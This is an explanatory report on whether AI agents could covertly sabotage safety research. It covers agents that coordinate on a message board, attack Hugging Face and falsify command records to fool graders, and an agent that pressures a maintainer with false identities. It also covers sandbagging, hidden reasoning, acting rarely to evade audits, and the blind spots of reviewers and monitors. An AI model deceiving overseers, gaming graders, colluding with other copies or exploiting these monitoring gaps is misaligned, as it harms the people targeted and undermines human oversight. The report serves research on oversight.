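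The agents left a great deal of evidence. Their messages survived, and so did their chains of thought, in which they wrote openly about cheating and being outside the permitted scope. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its side. At least 96 transcripts contain small tests in which an agent falsified part of the record of its own commands. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents tampered with the record to fool the automatic grader. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people.

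Even so, people were slow to understand what was happening. OpenAI's staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents using an earlier message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these alerts as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Conduct that leaves many traces can evidently go unnoticed for more than a week when nobody is looking for it, although research sabotage would have to go unnoticed for much longer to do lasting damage.

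Wijk and colleagues' investigation relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for use of the message board. It had found a smaller, overlapping set by searching for signs of the intrusion. An agent that pursued some private aim without using the message board or taking part in the intrusion would probably not have been in the sample.

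### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

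The conduct lasted from 25 to 28 July, and most of it was one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

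The agents again broke the rules to complete their assigned task. AISI had misconfigured some runs, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed that the people they were dealing with were part of a simulation.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. The public trail also made the activity easier to reconstruct. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but their monitoring had missed the activity of the preceding days.

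### What the agents carried from one task to the next

The main argument for reading these incidents as signs of goal coherence is that something persisted between runs, through the model's weights in one case and through leftover files in the other. OpenAI traces the first notes between its agents to training runs in May. On 6 July it replaced the shared service, which erased the existing messages. Two days later, agents had built a new message board. They were running a model trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left behind by earlier runs and used it to regain access to the service.

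The agents' methods did persist, however. They had learned to look for other agents and probe their surroundings when a task was difficult, and they did this whatever the task was. A research saboteur needs an aim that stays the same when the task changes and that sometimes conflicts with the task. In both incidents, the agents' actions served the result that the test appeared to reward, and they shared an aim because people had given them the same kind of assignment. Anthropic similarly interprets the milder misbehaviour of Opus 4.6 as pursuing assigned tasks to excess.

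The agents that gave up their own chance of passing are harder to explain this way. They put the group's progress ahead of the task OpenAI set them, and some wrote of duty to the "collective". A few reasoned that they had little to lose because their own attempts had already failed, and the model's training in collaboration may explain much of the rest. Still, these agents adopted an aim from other agents' messages. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, usually soon after they arrived.

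No agent warned a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six that considered it. This weakens the argument that a plan involving many copies would soon leak, at least for these models in this setting. A saboteur might not need every copy to share its aim if the others would help when asked or keep quiet. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

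However, the setting seems to have mattered a great deal. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of its public products. If agents held an aim firmly across contexts, their behavior should not depend so heavily on the wording of their instructions, unless they were concealing the aim in the more closely supervised setting. The experiments do not settle whether the agents lacked such an aim or concealed it, but concealment is less likely because they were open in their chains of thought during the attack.

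Neither incident tested whether agents would cooperate on something that none of their tasks rewarded. An experiment could test this by giving a few copies a hidden aim and the rest ordinary, unrelated research, then recording how many of the rest joined in, ignored requests to help, or reported them.

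## Whether agents can plan and act without showing it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought. An agent trying to sabotage research undetected would have to hide its plans better. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that the model might be able to carry out every task on its list of routes to harm, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and repeated attempts. Anthropic therefore did not rely much on limits to the model's general skill, and asked whether the model could carry out the tasks covertly and succeed on the first try. That depends on opaque reasoning (thinking that does not appear in the chain of thought), secret-keeping (acting on something without mentioning it), and careful and decisive action (choosing good opportunities and succeeding when it takes them).

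### Why long reasoning passes through text

Leading models use a design called the transformer, which writes text one token at a time. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Information moves only up the stack, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads with the rest of the text when it produces the next one. For each token, the model can therefore do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

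Planning a false result, as in the invented project, takes several steps in sequence. If there are too many steps for one pass through the model's layers, the agent has to write some of them down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. They break a model's calculation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest series in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. Adding up four numbers takes two steps in sequence, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such series between two points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, that means the work that goes into a single token. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest practical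 arrangement of the calculation, which is probably too hard to find for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits instead. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they found:

opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> *T*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text. For the longest text the model accepts, the limit is 11,662 sequential steps. Doubling the text's length raises this limit by only 20, so a longer text hardly increases the reasoning the model can do without writing. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can take up to about 1,000 times as many sequential steps, but it produces a readable token after each portion of those steps.

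An elementary operation is much smaller than a step of thought, so the limit of 11,662 doesn't measure how much planning fits into one token. Practical tests, such as Sinha and colleagues' addition task, suggest that not much fits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a result from complexity theory that low-depth calculations can't solve a general class of planning problems if some widely believed conjectures hold.

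Other designs could raise the limit a great deal. The table shows how opaque serial depth grows in four of them. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of each layer, *T* the number of tokens and *C* the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
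| Transformer that reasons in internal numbers instead of words | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in these terms |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in early 2026. It concluded from information about their architecture that none of them could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. This is stronger evidence than a low test score, which a model could get by hiding its ability or not trying hard enough. The memory files that agents use now do not raise this limit on hidden reasoning, as long as the files consist of ordinary, readable text. The conclusion holds only while developers keep using this kind of architecture.

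### How much models can do without written reasoning

Models that depend on written reasoning should do much worse without it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon on mathematics is much longer with a chain of thought than without one, but its public report gives neither figure. The figure without a chain of thought matters because a horizon of one minute would rule out many more covert plans than a horizon of half an hour. METR tested performance without reasoning on four benchmarks and also found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks.

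A model could also write its reasoning in a way that misleads readers, for example by using innocent words as a code. To test for this, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the wording. If the model had relied on a message hidden in the exact words, the paraphrase would have destroyed it and the model's performance would have dropped. The model did just as well with the paraphrase, so in mathematics it seems to rely on the meaning that people can read in its reasoning.

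However, a model has no obvious reason to disguise its work on a mathematics problem, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, in which models' reasoning contained unusual terms. The models used these terms consistently, but readers could not tell what they meant.

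Anthropic also considered whether a model could think about one thing while writing about another. Recent Claude models do slightly better on some problems if they first process meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated many times. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the model apparently uses some of these passes for calculation. But the filler carries no results from one pass to the next, so the model has to do almost all of this work in parallel. An agent might use filler to weigh several possible false figures at once, but not to follow a long series of moves and countermoves.

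Anthropic concludes only that if a topic does not appear legibly in the chain of thought, the model is probably not doing sophisticated sequential reasoning about it. On tasks that benefit from sequential reasoning, Mythos Preview should therefore perform significantly worse when it works covertly than when it works openly. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and it cites studies in which models left out important and unflattering information.

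Many harmful acts do not need much reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models, running each 475 times. All five cheated, often without discussing it in their chains of thought. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they both admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but the tests show that a model can break a rule without writing down a decision to break it.

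Subtle sandbagging may also take little sequential reasoning, as Anthropic acknowledges. To pick the less promising of two experiments, or to stop looking for a bug slightly too soon, an agent needs to recognise the better option and not take it. Anthropic has no broad assessment of which harmful tasks models can do without extended thinking. The limit on opaque reasoning is therefore good evidence against a carefully planned false result, but weak evidence against diffuse sabotage.

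### Keeping a secret

Even an agent that doesn't need written reasoning may still reveal its plan in what it writes. A saboteur has to keep its aim out of its reasoning, messages and notes throughout the project. It also has to do this during the developer's tests before release, or the developer may never give it the project.

Anthropic told models to complete a side task without being noticed. In attempts with long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8 per cent, an increase Anthropic calls modest but notable. If that rate applied to sabotage, a plan that needed one success would work about once in 26 attempts, and a plan that needed two independent successes about once in 700. Mythos Preview showed no clear improvement over Claude Opus in another test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own everyday use of the model.

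These tests may underestimate the model's ability to hide what it is doing. The model received its secret instructions in the prompt, so the information it had to conceal was in its context throughout. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have that aim in its weights and might be less likely to mention it. Mythos Preview could probably also tell that it was being tested, and might have let itself be caught. Anthropic tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, to check whether the original was refusing to misbehave, and that version did slightly worse. But Anthropic did not train any version for the test itself, because it thinks the obvious way to do so would produce unrealistically good results.

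Mythos Preview also had trouble keeping a simpler secret. Anthropic gave several models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another AI try to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent models kept the password reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and Mythos Preview did about as badly as the older Opus 4.5.

OpenAI studied whether reasoning models can control what they write in their chains of thought and found that they struggle to, even when researchers tell them that someone is monitoring the text. Larger models have more control, but all of them lose some of it as they reason for longer. A model planning sabotage would therefore find it hardest to keep the plans that need the most reasoning out of its chain of thought.

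Training could teach this control by accident. Developers reward a model during training for good results, and Anthropic tries not to let the reward depend on the chain of thought. If the reward did depend on it, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable and leave out the rest. Because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards had access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement-learning episodes (practice attempts at a task). These episodes involved only operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

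Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The same error affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models can't isolate its effect. Anthropic also began Mythos Preview's training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models. Some predecessors of those models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and Mythos Preview may have inherited the habit.

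### Choosing when to act

A saboteur that reasoned privately and kept its secret could still fail by acting at the wrong moment. Anthropic has no test specifically for choosing when to act, so it repeated its side-task tests and told the model to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. In one set, Mythos Preview attempted only one task and succeeded at it considerably more often than usual. In the other set, the instructions made it more selective but less successful. Anthropic suspects that the better result in the first set was a coincidence, or that opportunities there were easier to judge.

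A saboteur could also act so rarely that testing would be unlikely to catch it. Suppose a developer examines 2,000 sessions before release. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions has an 82 per cent chance of misbehaving in none of them. Over a million sessions after release, it would misbehave about 100 times. If it misjudges the rate and acts once in 1,000 sessions, its chance of doing nothing wrong in the developer's sample falls to 14 per cent.

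Anthropic tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when Anthropic gave them obvious help, and Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic conditions, every model's rate fell to zero. The models could also reason openly about each decision, which a saboteur would have to avoid doing.

A model that acts only under rare conditions does not need to control how often it acts. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions, and the company's audit failed to detect this behavior, although nobody had trained the model to conceal it. Those conditions did not occur in Anthropic's own use of its models at the time. Models' poor results on tests of deliberately acting rarely therefore offer some reassurance about a model that calculates its risks, but much less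 about one that misbehaves only in specific situations.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that a saboteur would do worse without a chance to practise. Mythos Preview never avoided a serious alert when it had only one attempt to disguise known misconduct in training records. With repeated attempts and feedback, it succeeded for about 40 per cent of the types of misconduct tested, though Anthropic considers the feedback unrealistically generous. METR found a similar weakness in agents from different companies. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an adversary's behaviour.

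Mythos Preview did worse on the password and rare-action tests than Opus 4.6, a less capable model, which surprised Anthropic. Deliberate underperformance would explain this, but Anthropic thinks it unlikely because the model would have had to plan a believable pattern of weak scores without leaving any sign of the plan in the transcripts. That argument is partly circular because it relies on the model being unable to plan covertly, which is what the tests are meant to check. The limit on opaque reasoning gives the argument some independent support, though choosing to do badly on a test may take very little planning. The same argument would be harder to make about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found could underperform in adversarial tests without being detected.

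### Whether agents are becoming harder to read

Overseers currently rely heavily on agents' written reasoning. A METR researcher who stood in for an AI model inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought the models of early 2026 would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because an agent has to write most of its notes where a monitor can read them.

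There are signs that this advantage is shrinking. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A model can become harder to monitor without becoming better at sabotage, for example if it writes less because the work is easier for it. Either way, overseers would lose evidence, and a record of clean transcripts would be less reassuring.

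So far, it has been easy to reconstruct what agents did. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR, October 2026), Rein judged that current AIs "still seem relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior from human reviewers", because the agents in recent incidents left extensive traces in their reasoning and in system logs. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing its conduct three minutes later.

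Known incidents are a biased sample because they would not include an agent that concealed its conduct well. Most of the agents in these incidents were also trying to complete a task and had little reason to hide from people, so their openness may reflect their goals more than their ability to hide. Rein also warns that logs and transcripts help only if the agent can't tamper with the systems that record and display them.

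The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR was somewhat reassured by the model's frequent and obvious cheating, because more serious problems would probably be visible too. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Better training could also cause such a drop. The drop would be more reassuring if the model still couldn't plan without writing or keep a password, provided that it wasn't deliberately failing tests of those abilities.

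## How often reviewers notice a wrong research result

An agent that hides its reasoning well still has to submit a result, and whether anyone detects a false one depends on who checks it and how. In the invented project, a colleague who reads only the write-up has little chance of noticing that 19 per cent was changed to 8, but one who counts the deceptive answers again would notice almost at once.

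A reviewer who corrects a wrong number prevents the harm even if they think the error was an honest mistake. But stopping the agent from trying again requires recognising that the error was deliberate. Most studies of review measure only whether reviewers find errors, which is easier than recognising sabotage.

### AI research systems that misreport their own work

Agents already produce misleading papers without being told to. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out a machine-learning project from hypothesis to finished paper. The researchers invented the task, which was to train a model to recognise strings of coloured shapes that satisfy a hidden rule. Because the task was new, the systems could not have memorised the answers.

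In one experiment, the team secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 per cent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent. It had often used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The team found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 had trained on the test answers.

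In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They gave each system five versions of a project, ranked by their scores on the training and validation data, which researchers use to develop a method. They then swapped the scores on the test data, which researchers should keep for a final check, so that the worst version appeared to do best. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version before the swap, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Choosing by test score exaggerates a method's success. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and are tested on 100 examples, the best of the five scores will average about 56 per cent.

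Shah presented the findings at a conference in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the opening of *Science*'s report, describes the conduct as making up data and "p-hacking" (repeating an experiment and reporting only the best outcome), which took a lot of sleuthing to find. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. Luo and colleagues' preprint supports a milder interpretation. They think the systems' internal scoring favoured quick routes to a high score, and they found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked flattering measures of success. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously, but that such systems already carry warnings that people must oversee every stage.

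These faults are closer to careless or expedient research than to sabotage, but they can be used to test review. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, and inserted the rarer faults by hand. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify the projects with the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

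| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

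The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it had the full record. A paper that reports one good run looks the same whether the system made one run or fifty, but the logs list every run.

Such an auditor would probably do worse than 74 per cent against a saboteur. Luo and colleagues told the model which fault to look for and gave it rules for finding it, and the systems it audited had not tried to keep anything out of the logs. But the auditor was a small model from 2025, so a current one might do better. Shenoy and colleagues tested the harder case of deliberate sabotage and found that human auditors with full records told sabotaged from honest safety research little better than chance. Their saboteur was a human expert, so the result is evidence that review is weak, but not that any current model could exploit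 the weakness.

### How many errors people and models find

Human reviewers miss most errors even in ordinary papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes a trial in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

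Early results for language models were similar. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 examples of papers with an inserted error that invalidated a key claim. GPT-5, the best model, located 39 per cent of the errors when it could list ten suspect passages per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports lower rates for systems that write a general review. Their reviews mentioned between 15 and 27 per cent of errors inserted into a finding, result or conclusion. The best system identified some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of its final review.

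Stronger models have since done much better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant, were in mathematics, numbers, citations or more general matters, such as whether the methods matched the results. The best system found 71 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81 per cent of those in the machine learning papers. Detection rates for three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points, so a developer that chose a weak reviewer would miss most of the errors a better one finds.

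Reviewers also found more errors when they checked the evidence itself. In astrophysics, an agent that could write and run code found 91 per cent of the numerical errors, while the same model found 79 per cent when it could only read the paper. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers found 47 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27 per cent. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew the literature.

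In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should have asked for. The models caught nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made later versions harder. Detection rates depend partly on how hard the planted errors are to find, so a rise from 39 per cent in one study to 81 per cent in another does not measure progress.

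Code review offers a cleaner comparison over time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested models on the same set of real bugs and counted how many appeared among each model's first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 48 per cent, and Claude Opus 5, released less than six months later, caught 72 per cent. Opus 5 caught 80 per cent of the bugs that people had found before merging the code into the main project and 64 per cent of those that people found only later, so bugs that got past human review tended to be harder for the model too. The set excludes bugs that nobody has found, and reviewers may do worse on those.

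AI reviewers check material that human reviewers neglect, such as code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the authors' code, and one thought a human reviewer would not have done so. That scientist added that if the reported fault was real, the paper's core data were wrong. Another said a criticism seemed correct but could not be certain without reading all the code. An AI reviewer can therefore find a fault that the person responsible for checking it doesn't have time to confirm.

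### When agents produce more than people can review

The studies above measure how well reviewers do when they read the work. At companies where agents write most of the code, people read less of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

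The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

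Less human review did not obviously lower quality. The company reversed slightly fewer of its changes than before, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to need a bug fix within two weeks. This is some evidence that automated review catches many ordinary faults. But a company reverses a change only if someone notices that it is wrong, so a stable reversal rate is much weaker evidence about errors that nobody notices. He and colleagues also caution that these measures miss some defects and long-term problems. They studied only one company, which has unlimited budgets for AI tools and produces commercial software rather than research.

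Other evidence on human review is mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that the added volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It quotes one company's instruction to its agents that people must not review code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than human-written code. Both findings could hold if people scrutinise some of the agents' work more closely while letting more of it through unread.

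AI developers are under similar pressure, since OpenAI's research organisation was already using more than three days of agent work for each day of human labour. They could focus human review on the most important results, which would protect against a false answer to an important question. This would protect less against small weaknesses spread across work that nobody considers important enough to read.

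### Why sandbagging is hard to recognise

A reviewer can prove a falsified number wrong by comparing it with whatever it contradicts, such as the raw data. When an agent sandbags on research, however, every number in its report may be correct, because the agent has only tried a weaker idea or stopped searching too early, as honest agents often do. To detect this, a reviewer would have to know what the agent could have achieved, and no record of its actions shows that. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test were a milder version of this problem, since an expert could at least tell what information should have been there.

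Anthropic's automated auditor missed three models out of ten. One of them was a research sandbagger, and that miss fits this explanation. In a separate exercise, a person working with an automated auditor examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, along with two harmless models for comparison. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. One miss can't establish how often sandbagging goes undetected, and the saboteurs in the second exercise were easier to catch because they were overt and a person helped with the audit.

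A developer could look for a pattern over many tasks instead of judging each one. Suppose an agent could succeed at 70 per cent of its safety experiments but deliberately lowers its success rate to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the developer would need about 1,400 comparable tasks done honestly and 1,400 done with the agent holding back. Agents now do enough work to supply that many tasks, but honest results are harder to get, because an agent that always holds back on safety research never shows its honest success rate. Comparing its safety research with its other work would help only if the two were equally difficult.

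### How many flags are right

Even a good review produces mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare. Suppose agents complete 10,000 pieces of work, of which 1 per cent contain sabotage, and a review has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. It flags 80 of the 100 sabotaged pieces and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags, or about 7 per cent, are right. In general,

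share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of work that contains sabotage, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If investigating each flag took 90 minutes, the developer would spend about 1,600 hours to find 80 cases, and would still miss 20.

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching more sabotage. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only to 9 per cent if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Keeping detection at 80 per cent and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the share to 45 per cent. With the same level of sabotage and the rates that Luo and colleagues measured with full logs, fewer than 3 per cent of flags would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues calculate a share of 1.6 per cent for their human auditors.

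The studies of planted errors suggest that AI reviewers might do better, but they don't measure how often those reviewers would raise false alarms when looking for sabotage. Litvak did not measure false positives, and his best system made 512 comments to catch 71 errors. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10 per cent for most systems on unaltered papers, but they count a flag as correct if it identifies a genuine mistake, even though an honest mistake would be a false alarm for someone looking for sabotage.

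A second review of the flagged work would help. If it had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 64 of the 80 sabotaged pieces and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so 39 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice it would probably help less, because honest work that looks odd to one reviewer will often look odd to the next. The 1 per cent rate of sabotage is also invented, and nobody knows the real one. One confirmed case would sharply raise the estimate, because the developer would then have reason to suspect all the model's other work.

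### What repeated acts do to the odds

If each act of sabotage independently has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, twenty acts will all go unnoticed about 36 per cent of the time. For sixty acts, this falls to about 5 per cent, so even a weak review would probably expose a long campaign.

The conclusion fails if the reviewers have a shared blind spot. Suppose there is an even chance that they can't see the agent's kind of sabotage at all, and otherwise they notice each act 10 per cent of the time. The average chance per act is still 5 per cent. But the probability that all sixty acts escape is now

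0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.50

which is about ten times as high as before. If the reviewers have the blind spot, six hundred acts would be as safe as sixty. The independent calculation therefore gives the lowest chance of escape for a given average rate of detection, provided that reviewers do not become more alert as odd results accumulate. If they do, an agent that repeats itself runs a greater risk than the calculation suggests.

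The eleven systems that Litvak compares did not miss errors independently. If they had, all eleven together would have missed fewer than one error in 5,000, but they missed seven in 100. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so repeated checks by one model may add almost nothing. Different models' misses were only partly correlated, so pooling the models raised the number of errors found per 100 from 71 to 93.

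An agent and its reviewer may miss more of the same faults when both are copies of one model, even without cooperating. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Opus 4.6, and considered whether those models might be covering for it. Its staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings, including a substantial minority selected without relying on the models' scores, and did not find many important problems that the models had missed. That is reassuring about misconduct a person can recognise in a transcript, but human readers could also miss sandbagging that looks like ordinary weakness.

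## How developers and METR have judged the capability so far

AI developers can't count on review to catch sabotage, so they have based their case for safety partly on what their models can't do. Anthropic has set out this argument in the most detail. In the ten months from October 2025, it withdrew one claim after another about what its models couldn't do, and in August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk.

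| Published | Models | Risk rating | Inability that Anthropic still relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, not negligible | Unreliable on complex tasks beyond tens of minutes, and unable to cover its tracks on them |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Limited reliability on long plans and limited opaque reasoning |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Limited ability to act covertly and succeed first time |
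| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |

The ratings cover every way a model's own misaligned actions might contribute to a catastrophe, so research sabotage is only part of what they measure. They also have no numbers attached, so nobody can calculate how much worse "low" is than "very low". Anthropic's staff could not agree on a precise probability in 2025.

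### Claude Opus 4

In its pilot report, Anthropic cited basic mistakes as evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable. Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, called programming functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments into account numbers it had made up. Anthropic argued that such a model would fail at sabotage visibly and often enough for staff to notice a pattern.

Three tests supported the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks, even when told to. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary job and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. With extended thinking on, Opus 4 was "completely incapable" of keeping the side task out of its reasoning. In the second test, it was told to do machine-learning research badly on purpose while a weaker model watched. Its attempts were either obvious often enough to be caught or still produced adequate research.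 In the third test, it had to choose how often to misbehave under occasional spot checks, and it did extremely poorly.

The research test is the closest of the three to the invented project, and its results suggest that Opus 4 could not have succeeded at that project. But Anthropic was not confident that it had gotten the model's best performance on any of the three tests, and thought better prompts might noticeably raise the scores.

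METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim about reliability and mostly accepted the one about concealment, but objected that Anthropic had not said how complex a task must be for that claim to apply. METR suggested expressing this complexity as the length of task that the model could not complete covertly. Anthropic could then have retested the claim on each new model to see how much of the limit remained.

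METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that the tests would not reveal. Anthropic thought that a model with a deceptive motive would show some sign of it in what it wrote or did. METR replied that holding a misaligned goal, or noticing that one is being tested, takes little thought, and that Opus 4 could be doing a significant amount of such "instinctual" reasoning without anyone noticing. In the invented project, an agent might prefer the experiment less likely to expose a useless safeguard, without ever writing down why. Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4's training probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its extended thinking.

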